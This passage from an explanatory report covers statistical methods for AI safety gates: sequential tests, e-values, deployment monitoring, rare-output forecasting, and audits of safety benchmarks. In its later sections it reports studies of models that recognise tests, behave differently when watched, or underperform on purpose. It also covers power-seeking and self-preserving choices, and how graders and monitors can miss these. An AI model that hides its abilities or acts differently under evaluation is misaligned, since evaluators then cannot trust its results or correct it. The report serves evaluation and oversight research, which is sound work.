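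The developer can repair the three-look test above by moving the looks from 59, 93 and 124 trials to 72, 109 and 141, while still allowing zero, one and two successes. This lowers the chance of clearing a model at the threshold from 9.3% to 4.9%. A model with a 1% success rate passes the revised test 86% of the time, after an average of about 100 trials, compared with 87% under the fixed 124-trial plan. The developer therefore saves about a fifth of the trials on average, but some tests will run to 141.

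This plan is close to the Pocock design, which applies the same standard at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming design is very strict early on and close to the ordinary standard at the end. In Patra and Jha's example, its threshold is about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end. The Pocock design suits small-sample gates better, because meeting a threshold of 0.005 for a gate at 5% would take 104 clean trials, so a small test could never pass a model at its halfway look.

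*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to records of 206 vision-language models, which process images and text, on 31 benchmarks. Evaluators who accepted an interval of ±2.5 percentage points around a model's score could stop at a fifth of the usual cost. Stopping when more data added little precision saved 44% of the cost and widened the interval by only 0.132 points.

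Those savings won't apply to a gate with a low threshold. An interval of ±2.5 points is narrow for a model that scores 60% on a benchmark but very wide when the question is whether a success rate is below 5%. The method also assumes that results are independent, that the number of looks is fixed beforehand, and that the test statistic roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when successes are rare. Arviv and colleagues include a stopping rule that suits a gate, which ends the test once the score is confidently above or below a set threshold. For a gate with a small sample, that rule needs exact binomial calculations like those in the three-look example.

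### E-values and the right to stop at any time

A group-sequential design guarantees its error rate only if the developer checks results at the planned points. Real tests get interrupted, run out of money or continue because an executive wants more evidence. E-values remain valid in all these cases.

*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) defines an e-value as the value of a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. The paper explains this as a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, if it is true. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor shouldn't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence against it.

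For the gate, the hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least 5% of the time. A bettor who thinks the true rate is 1% can stake everything on each trial at these odds:

- a clean trial multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042
- a success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

If the model's failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. At a rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.96, and the bettor loses money on average. The model passes if the money ever reaches $20, which takes 73 clean trials. The steps are the same as in Wald's test, but the upper limit is slightly higher and there is no lower limit.

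The error guarantee holds because the bets are fair. Suppose the bettor faces a dangerous model and quits on reaching $20. No quitting rule can make fair bets profitable on average, so the average final sum is at most $1. If more than one bettor in twenty finished with $20, the average would exceed $1. A dangerous model therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often staff check the results and whatever their reason for stopping. For a general error limit α, the pass mark is 1/α.

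This also lets a developer resume a test. If the budget runs out after 51 clean trials, the bettor has $8.19, which isn't enough to pass. Once the developer can fund more trials, another 22 clean ones complete the test. Grünwald and colleagues call this optional continuation and show that e-values from successive tests can be multiplied, even when the results of one test determine whether the next takes place. All the bets must concern the same model, so if staff patch it, the bettor starts again with $1.

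Patra and Jha explain that a method that controls errors at every possible stopping time is usually less powerful, at any sample size chosen in advance, than the best test designed for that size, and can't be more powerful. In their simulation with 100 looks, the e-value method found false effects in only 2.2% of studies, well below its 5% limit, and this unused error allowance accounts for part of the loss of power.

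The number of trials needed also depends on the bet. Someone who bets that the model never succeeds gains 5.3% on each clean trial and passes the model after 59, but a single success leaves them with nothing, so this bet reproduces the zero-tolerance test. Someone who bets on a 2% success rate needs 97 clean trials but keeps 40% of their money after a success. The developer should choose the bet before testing, based on the success rate it expects from an acceptable model.

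Correlated trials are still a problem with e-values. If the developer runs 73 attacks on one practice network and all of them fail, the bettor reaches $20. But once the early failures suggest that the model can't breach this network, the remaining bets are much better than fair for the bettor. The bettor should therefore bet once per randomly drawn task, however many attempts the task includes.

#### Bayesian stopping

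Patra and Jha note that decisions based on Bayesian analysis can still have a high error rate under repeated checking, depending on the prior. Some statisticians argue that Bayesian analysis makes these precautions unnecessary, because the updated probabilities depend only on the data and the prior, not on why testing stopped. They are right about the probabilities, but that does not guarantee a low error rate for the decisions.

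A developer might start from a uniform prior and clear a model as soon as there is a 95% probability that its success rate is below 5%. The model can then pass after 58 trials with no successes, 92 with one or 123 with two. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% has a 9.7% chance of passing by trial 123. A developer that wants to limit false clearance should therefore simulate its Bayesian rule on models at the threshold before using it.

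*Knowing When to Stop* describes the UK AI Security Institute's *optstop* tool, which uses Bayesian stopping for a different purpose. The tool stops testing when the 97% interval around a score is narrower than a chosen width, by default five percentage points. The validation covered three kinds of scoring at three levels of performance, with 2,000 planned trials in each of the nine settings. The tool would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, and scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was smallest on average for pass-or-fail scoring, at 59% to 84%, because a single pass or fail carries little information.

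A narrow interval doesn't necessarily show whether a model passes the gate. With a 5% threshold, an interval from 3% to 7.5% is narrow enough for the tool to stop, but the true rate could still be above or below the threshold. An interval from 6% to 20% is too wide for the tool to stop, even though the model has clearly failed.

Low success rates also make the interval narrow before there is much evidence. In a simulation with a success rate of about 1%, the tool without its safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, when the rate in the full data was 0.65%. The safeguard, which treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is very low, delayed stopping to 910 trials and brought the estimate to 0.8%. By default, it applies only below 1%, and none of the nine validation settings scored that low. In another simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value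 94% of the time did so only about 80%. The tool can save computing time on ordinary benchmarks, but a gate needs a rule tied to its threshold.

#### Choosing the next question as well as when to stop

A developer can also use early results to decide what to test next. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right, then ask the questions that should be most informative. They report the result as a confidence sequence, a series of ranges updated during the test, with a set chance (such as 95%) that all of them contain the true score. The developer can therefore stop at any time and use the current range.

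Using old models' results this way is safer than building them into a prior, because the range remains valid even when the predictions are poor, as they will be if the new model is much more capable than its predecessors. Poor predictions only make the range shrink more slowly. It also shrinks slowly if the method concentrates on a few questions and almost never asks the others. In experiments on several synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the more elaborate methods. The paper is a preliminary version. Its range applies to a fixed set of questions, not to dangerous tasks in general.

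Zhou and colleagues study an auditor who searches a system for failure modes. They define a failure mode as any group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the total and on which performance falls below a target. The auditor uses e-values to test two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the system has no failure mode, and rejecting it shows that the system is flawed. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget, and the system passes only if the auditor can reject this hypothesis. Passing therefore requires evidence against danger, as it does at a gate that presumes a model is dangerous.

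The method was tested on science questions with a simulated weakness in chemistry, and on a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. In the clinical data, the model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. With the location of the chemistry weakness given in advance, an auditor could expose it in 15 to 25 observations.

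Those small numbers are for proving that a system is flawed. The paper proves that a test that remains valid whenever the auditor stops can't usefully pass a system before the budget is used up, because a better question might still have found a flaw. In the experiments, auditors with fixed, uninformed strategies often passed systems that did have a failure mode. Those passes were statistically correct, since they meant only that this auditor wouldn't find the flaw. A pass shows that the system itself has no flaw only if the auditor would eventually find any flaw that exists, and then only in the limit of a very large budget. A developer can therefore use adaptive testing to stop dangerous models early, but should expect to use the full budget to clear a model.

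### Monitoring after a pass

After a model passes the gate and people start using it, their use provides more evidence than testing could, because users make far more attempts than testers do. The developer can use this evidence to decide whether to widen access, provided that it counts the right things.

The relevant exposure is the number of attempts at the dangerous task, so a million conversations about cooking provide no evidence about network intrusion. If only 10,000 conversations involve a serious attempt and monitoring finds no success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate. That assumes the monitor catches every success. If it catches 30% of them, the record is equivalent to only 3,000 attempts and the bound rises to 0.1%. The developer has to measure the monitor's detection rate separately, by planting known successes and counting how many it flags.

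#### Widening access in steps

Releasing a model gradually limits the harm done before anyone notices a problem. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and the developer reviews the record at set points and withdraws the model if it finds any success. If the first review comes after 100,000 attempts, about ten successes will have occurred. If the developer reviews at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, an average of 4.2 successes will occur before withdrawal. If it reviews each time the total doubles, starting at 1,000, the average falls to 1.4. If monitoring catches only half the successes, that average roughly doubles, to 2.9.

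Releasing a model to one group of users at a time helps only if the developer can withdraw it quickly and each group resembles the next. Companies that pass a background check will produce a reassuring record, but that record won't predict what happens when anonymous users get access.

#### What a safe record is worth

A clean record by itself justifies little. If the true success rate is the highest one consistent with n safe attempts at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts is 95%.

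People who are reassured by a safe record are usually also relying on other evidence, such as the tests the model passed before release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how to combine the two for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021), using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only the part of its prior belief that it can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for the rest.

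In a simple version, the developer is confident to degree θ that the model will never cause the harm, and says nothing about how dangerous it is otherwise. After n safe attempts, the chance that the next m are also safe is at least the smallest value, over all success rates p, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst case is a moderately dangerous model, because a very dangerous one would probably have caused harm already and a barely dangerous one will probably not cause any for a while longer. The table gives the resulting upper limit on the chance of harm during the next step.

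| Size of the next step (m), compared with the safe record (n) | Chance of harm if θ is 90% | Chance of harm if θ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many attempts | 0.4% | 3% |
| As many again | 2.6% | 17% |
| Ten times as many | 7.3% | 40% |

The result depends only on the ratio of m to n. This supports the common practice of widening access in proportion to the safe record, and it shows why jumping from a small trial to a general release loses most of the benefit. The table also shows how much the result depends on θ, which has to come from evidence gathered before release, so a developer whose gate consisted of 20 clean trials will struggle to defend a θ of 90%.

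The calculation assumes that the model, its users and its tools stay the same, so the record has to start again when a tool is added or a new jailbreak becomes popular.

#### Noticing a change

Conditions change, so the developer also needs to know when a safe model has become unsafe. To detect this, the developer can run the same betting method in reverse. The hypothesis is now that the success rate is an acceptable 0.1%, and the bettor wagers that it has risen to 1%.

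A long safe record can make a simple monitor slower to react. A bettor who starts with $1 on the day the rate rises will reach $20 after about 275 attempts on average. If the bettor has already bet on 1,000 clean attempts by then, most of the money is gone, and reaching $20 takes about 920 attempts.

Change detection avoids this problem by allowing for the trouble to have begun at any point. One method, Shiryaev–Roberts, adds up the winnings of imaginary bettors, with a new one starting at each attempt. Zhou and colleagues use a weighted version in their audits, because an auditor may need a while to find a weak spot. The unweighted version suits a monitor that runs indefinitely, but a monitor that keeps starting afresh will sooner or later raise a false alarm. To average no more than one false alarm in 10,000 attempts, the developer can set the alarm to go off when the total winnings reach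 $10,000. The monitor then takes roughly 350 attempts to detect the rise to 1%, by which time three or four attempts have succeeded.

Three or four successes may be tolerable if each is a minor breach, such as a reply that should have been a refusal. If each could be a working cyberattack, the developer should investigate the first one and reserve statistical monitoring for more common warning signs.

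#### Forecasting rare behaviour from common queries

Waiting for a model to succeed at a harmful task is a poor plan when the first success could be a disaster. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare harmful outputs before any occur. A model's reply to a query varies at random, so a query that it almost always refuses may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it even when ordinary tests would show no harmful outputs, either by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text or by sampling many replies.

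Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few riskiest queries. The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability, takes the top ten and fits a line to show how the riskiest query gets worse as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, the fitted relationship is a power law:

−ln Q(n) = A n^(−k),

where A and k are constants estimated from those ten queries.

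For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If Q is the riskiest query's chance, each tenfold increase in queries divides −ln Q by 1.5. Extending that pattern gives a forecast for Q of 0.2% at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000. An ordinary test that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful output.

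Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against the results from sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

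They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across a deployment of up to 500,000 queries. That chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful output, because small chances add up. Other experiments tested whether particular system prompts (the instructions a business gives the model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, and the results were similarly useful.

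A tenfold error is large for a gate, since it is the difference between needing 300 clean trials and needing 3,000. The errors in the riskiest-query forecasts averaged 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The fit depends on only ten queries and comes without a margin of error. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, whereas real deployments can involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but haven't tested it.

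The method also works best when a program can recognise the harmful output. In the most realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. A developer can't do this with day-long intrusion attempts that experts have to grade. But for outputs that a program can score, the forecast makes better use of a clean test than the rule of three, because it distinguishes queries that came close to producing harmful output from those that never would.

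The developer can also use these forecasts to monitor a deployment, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and estimating how much longer the deployment can run before a harmful output becomes likely. Live data also reduces the risk that the test queries differ from what users ask.

### Harm that monitoring finds too late

Monitoring detects harm and near misses only after they have reached someone. Cutting off a user's access doesn't retrieve the instructions they copied, and the developer can't monitor published copies of a model that run on other people's computers. Some harms also leave no trace in the logs, where a person who gets useful advice on a pathogen and carries on in a private laboratory looks the same as a student who has finished an essay. A gate for such harms has to rely almost entirely on evidence gathered before release.

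Real attackers also change prompts that fail and share those that work, whereas Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt and deployments in which queries resemble those in the test. A jailbreak that one person in 100,000 discovers by luck can spread to thousands of people by the next day, and the success rate then jumps without a gradual rise that a monitor could detect.

A model, or someone tampering with it, may behave well until testing ends. Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a valid certificate covers behaviour only during the assessment. Singh also shows that continued monitoring can limit later harm if the certificate can be revoked. The developer should therefore decide before release which results will reverse a pass, who can act on them and how quickly.

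## Errors that more trials do not remove

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 0.3% on 2,189 multiple-choice questions from a cybersecurity benchmark. If the questions were independent trials, that result would put the model's true rate of correct answers below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. After researchers raised the limit on answer length, the score was 81.4%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) explains that the original limit was below the minimum the server accepted, so the server rejected every request, and the scoring program found a few correct letters in the error messages. Asking more questions would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting this error.

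Random error shrinks as trials accumulate. Systematic error pushes every result the same way, so it stays the same size however many trials the developer runs. A sensitivity factor, s, describes it as the share of the model's true success rate that the test detects. If the true rate is p, the test measures about s × p, so

upper bound on p = measured upper bound / s.

Suppose a test draws out only a quarter of the success rate that a determined user could reach. The 1% upper bound from 299 clean trials then becomes a 4% bound on that user's success rate. If the true rate is 4%, even a million trials will measure it as 1%, give or take 0.02 percentage points.

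| Sensitivity factor (s) | Bound after 299 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 598 |
| 0.25 | 4% | 1,197 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

A developer can make up for a known factor by running more trials, but can't find an unknown one that way. Finding it requires a different kind of check for each cause.

### Weak elicitation

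A model may fail because testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With new scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first test therefore had a sensitivity factor of 0.07 (5% divided by 71%), which would turn a 1% bound into 14%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR that, on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

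A test can also understate a model's abilities if the budget for each attempt is too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, letting them read and write 10 to 1,000 times as much text as usual and submit answers repeatedly. Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate each generation by more than the last. A developer that keeps its budget constant to make its gates comparable may therefore underestimate how much its models have improved.

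To check for this problem, staff can plot success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, the result depends on that limit as well as on the model. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and caps on the number of turns can also flatten it. If the model never succeeds, the curve is zero at every budget, so staff have to plot completed steps or results on easier tasks instead.

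Running out of budget doesn't by itself show that a model's score is too low. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its budget limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a cybersecurity benchmark, yet a much larger budget barely improved its score. Hitting the limit is therefore a reason to plot the model's score against its budget.

Part of the gain that McFadyen and colleagues found came from repeated submissions. If a threat model already counts the attacker's retries in K, the developer shouldn't count them again in the sensitivity factor.

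### Tasks that do not represent the threat

Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers can clear a model for failing a proxy task only if success at that task is necessary for success at the real one. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can discover new software flaws. An attacker who already has a stolen password may not need a new flaw, so a model that fails every trial could still carry out the rest of the intrusion.

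According to the summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the gap between testing and real use can make test results overstate practical performance as well as miss relevant behaviour. This gap creates uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that a model has a hidden ability.

A developer can check a proxy on people known to be capable of the real task. If one of them fails the proxy, passing it isn't necessary for doing the real task. If ten try it and all pass, up to 26% of capable people might still fail, by the same rule for clean trials. Even a large study of this kind covers only human methods. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet justify a proxy for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use a method that no person would.

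A related weakness of behavioural tests is that a model can avoid harm simply by being incompetent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents in situations where the next tap could, for instance, approve a payment. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, but it made the safe choice in 19.0% and did nothing relevant in the other 71.5%.

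When AutoGLM acted on the decision it faced, it chose wrongly a third of the time. A more skilful successor that acted every time but chose no better could therefore take the unsafe action in 33% of cases rather than 9.5%. Developers can detect this risk by recording "did nothing relevant" as a separate outcome, as Tang and colleagues did.

### Graders that miss successes

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five public benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 of them, or 10.7%, the agent had completed the task but the automatic grader had missed it. Another seven tasks were broken. Grader error rates differed widely between benchmarks. One grader had wrongly failed 5 of 23 attempts, while another had no detected errors in 24.

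A developer can't apply the 10.7% directly to its own gate, because the share of recorded failures that are really successes depends on how often the model succeeds. If the model never succeeds, the share is zero. Grader sensitivity, the chance that the grader recognises a success when one occurs, can carry over to another gate, but an audit of failures alone can't measure it.

Sensitivity varies greatly, sometimes for trivial reasons. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, one AI grader recognised 70 of 72 correct answers. A stricter program treated "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers, and a better method of finding the final answer in the agent's output raised the program's sensitivity by 60 percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of error that people found in conversations with a transaction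 agent. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a report of no errors from the judge puts no limit on the true error rate.

#### Planting known successes

Staff can obtain that data by planting known successes among the transcripts, as they would to test a monitor. The planted cases should resemble what a model would produce, because a grader can be good at recognising the expected solution and still miss an unexpected one. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, the experts' own solutions scored 96.2% on average under the grading rules, but reviewers found that 9 of 168 agent attempts had been wrongly marked as failures.

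The standard correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where specificity is the chance that the grader correctly marks a failure as a failure. The formula suits a benchmark with many successes, but it is little use for a clean test. If specificity is perfect, the corrected rate is zero whatever the sensitivity, and if specificity is 99%, the corrected rate is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor at telling successes from failures.

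At a gate, the developer can instead divide the upper bound on the measured rate by a lower bound on the grader's sensitivity. Suppose the grader finds 18 of 20 planted successes. To keep the total error within 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for each bound. The lower bound on sensitivity is then 68%, and 299 clean trials give an upper bound of 1.23% on the measured rate, so the bound on the true rate is 1.8%. If the grader finds all 20, the bound on the true rate is 1.5%, and lowering it to 1% takes 442 clean trials.

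Planting more cases makes the estimate of the grader's sensitivity more precise, but it doesn't show that the grader will do as well on the real transcripts as on the planted cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) says a larger calibration sample can't remove the need for this assumption. The developer should plant new cases for each new model, because a more capable model may succeed in ways the old cases don't cover.

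*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers to treat a 0% score over many trials as a sign of broken tasks or graders before concluding that the model is incapable. This is awkward for a safety gate, where the developer hopes for a score of zero.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform on them

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

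Those scores show what models can recognise when asked, but models seldom mention a test unprompted. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning, in every condition. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure hidden awareness. But a developer that only searches the written reasoning for mentions of a test could easily miss a model that has recognised one.

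Researchers disagree about how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which altering this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing statements of awareness had little or no effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The evidence doesn't support a general correction, so the developer has to measure the effect on its own model.

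Recognition matters in a test of ability if the model then tries less hard, and in a test of safeguards or alignment if it then behaves better than usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Under a presumption of danger, declining is the right response, and the gate should stay shut.

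Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of the model's awareness of being tested alongside every safety result. A developer can also compare the model's behaviour on tasks it easily identifies as tests with its behaviour on tasks it tends to take for real use. If the dangerous behaviour never appears in either group, the comparison is uninformative, so the developer should compare a more common behaviour, such as refusing requests or cutting corners.

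#### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

Recovering the hidden ability was easier than detecting that it was hidden. Changing the prompts did not recover it reliably, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The same training also improved some honest models, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. A gate decision depends on what the model can do after such training, so the reason for the improvement matters less.

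Taylor and colleagues caution that the researchers had trained the models to underperform, and that such models may be easier to restore than ones that underperform without being trained to. The tasks also had clear correct answers. Training on other tasks didn't restore performance, so a developer needs correct demonstrations of the dangerous task or a close substitute.

### Carrying the factor into the decision

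The developer can also use a trained copy to estimate how much the standard test misses. Suppose the model solves 8 of 100 moderately difficult tasks under the standard test, and a copy trained on similar tasks solves 32. The estimated sensitivity factor is 8/32, or a quarter, and dividing the 1% bound by this factor raises it to 4%.

That estimate has its own random error. With these counts, the true ratio between the copies could plausibly be as high as 7, which would raise the bound to about 7%. The ratio may also differ for harder tasks. In this example, training multiplied the odds of success by 5.4. If it does the same for the dangerous task, a 1% rate becomes 5.2% rather than 4%. A comparison on easy tasks therefore tends to understate the ratio on hard ones.

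If the same grader marks both copies, its misses roughly cancel out of the ratio, so the developer has to multiply the elicitation factor by a separate factor for the grader. A quarter for elicitation and 90% for the grader give 0.225, and the bound becomes 4.4%. Staff should avoid multiplying factors that measure the same shortfall, such as separate factors for poor prompting and sandbagging when the trained copy has corrected both.

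When a developer can't estimate s, it can still publish the lowest value at which the model would pass. With 299 clean trials and a 5% danger threshold, the model still passes if the test draws out at least a fifth of the true success rate. With 59 clean trials, the smallest number that can pass a model, the test has to draw out practically all of it. Because that minimum leaves no room for systematic error, there is good reason to run more trials, even though they can't correct the error.

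A trained copy can also reveal a broken test. If the copy has learned to do a task but still scores zero, staff should look for a fault in the task, the tools or the grader.

### Whether anyone can show inability

AI companies have long justified releases by arguing that a model can't do dangerous things. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that such arguments would fail within a year. OpenAI had abandoned the argument for hacking by the time it classified Astra as Critical in 2026. Researchers dispute whether any test could support the argument where developers still rely on it.

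Some argue that evaluations give only lower bounds on capability, because a failure may mean only that nobody has found the right way to elicit the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the milder claim that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and describe the elicitation methods they used.

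*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for a model's ability, but can establish a maximum only if the model cooperates. The argument concerns the distinctions an agent can draw between inputs, and it applies even when elicitation is good. A wine taster who can tell ten vintages apart can pretend to tell only three apart, but a taster who can tell only three apart can't fake the other seven. Similarly, a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can answer as though it didn't, whereas a model that draws coarser ones will eventually reveal this in its answers.

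The proof covers a fixed model that can carry out any strategy its perception allows. Mahran treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that training restored hidden performance. But it does mean that asking an unchanged model more questions can't establish whether it is hiding something.

The other side argues for a narrower claim, that particular attackers won't get a model to do something. To support it, evaluators have to do better than those attackers, but they don't have to find the model's absolute limit. Barnett and Thiergart, among the firmest critics of upper bounds, accept that this may be possible for misuse if evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training while the public has only monitored access. Shah and colleagues likewise propose that evaluators put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. They concede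 that further improvement is always possible and that nobody has settled how much effort is enough.

The two positions are compatible once the claim is limited to a specific attacker, level of access and period of time. Trials cannot show that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, but evidence could support or refute the claim that users without access to the model's files won't succeed more than 1% of the time in the next six months.

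The most direct evidence would come from a contest in which the developer gives an independent team the access, money and time it expects an attacker to have, then compares the team's success rate with its own. If the outsiders do better, the developer's test has failed as an upper bound. The claim that it is an upper bound becomes more credible if they do worse in repeated contests, on easier tasks where both sides sometimes succeed. The record after release also matters, but if users never exceeded the developer's estimate for ten earlier models, the chance of their doing so for the next could still be as high as 26%, even if the models were comparable.

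Other facts can settle a case without a contest. An evaluator's advantage disappears if someone publishes or steals the model's files, because attackers can then fine-tune the model too. An upper bound is weak if the success rate is still rising as the budget grows, or if a trained copy succeeds where the original failed. It is stronger if a copy trained on correct demonstrations still fails the dangerous task but does well on its easier parts. New methods will keep appearing after release, so the developer should give the bound an expiry date and repeat the tests when a better method appears.

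None of this helps much with a model that might act on its own. Evaluators then have no outside attacker to outperform, and the model may be better at using its abilities than they are at drawing them out. Training on demonstrations can still expose an ability that people already understand, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that nobody can write demonstrations of an attack that no person has thought of. For this kind of danger, those who argue that tests show only a lower bound on a model's abilities have the better case, and a gate needs evidence from controls on what the model can reach as well as from tests of what it can do.

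## What published evaluations could and could not rule out

A developer's safety report usually gives scores and a verdict, and readers have to work out for themselves whether the scores support the verdict. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. Six questions, which draw on the template that Kaur proposes for reporting clean tests, help to fill the gap:

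- Claim: who is supposed to be unable to do what, with which tools and how many attempts?
- Threshold: what success rate would have counted as dangerous, and did the developer set it before testing?
- Trials: how many were there, how many succeeded, and what is the exact upper bound?
- Independence: how many different tasks, people or networks do the trials cover?
- Stopping rule: did the testers fix the number of trials in advance, and have they reported every test they ran?
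- Sensitivity: would the test have found the capability in a model known to have it?

The claim comes first because the other answers depend on it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a dangerous-capability test measures what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. A score can't show that unless the report specifies the actor. If a report leaves out one of the six answers, the omission should count against the claim, because the developer could have supplied it.

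### Two audits of negative results

Kaur (2026) checks whether eight widely used test suites have enough prompts to rule out low harm rates. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. None has the 2,995 needed to rule out a 0.1% rate; the largest has 2,100. For five of the suites, the table shows how often a model with each harm rate would give no harmful answers.

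| Suite | Prompts | Clean result at a 1% harm rate | Clean result at a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

The calculation uses only the size of each suite, and Kaur assumes the harm rates. Two of these suites would be poor evidence about harmful answers however large they were. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A model could do well on both and still write harmful instructions when asked.

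The count of seven could also change if the prompts in a test are not independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If AdvBench had ten prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.1, which Kaur uses as an example rather than a measurement, its 520 prompts would be worth about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out the 1% rate.

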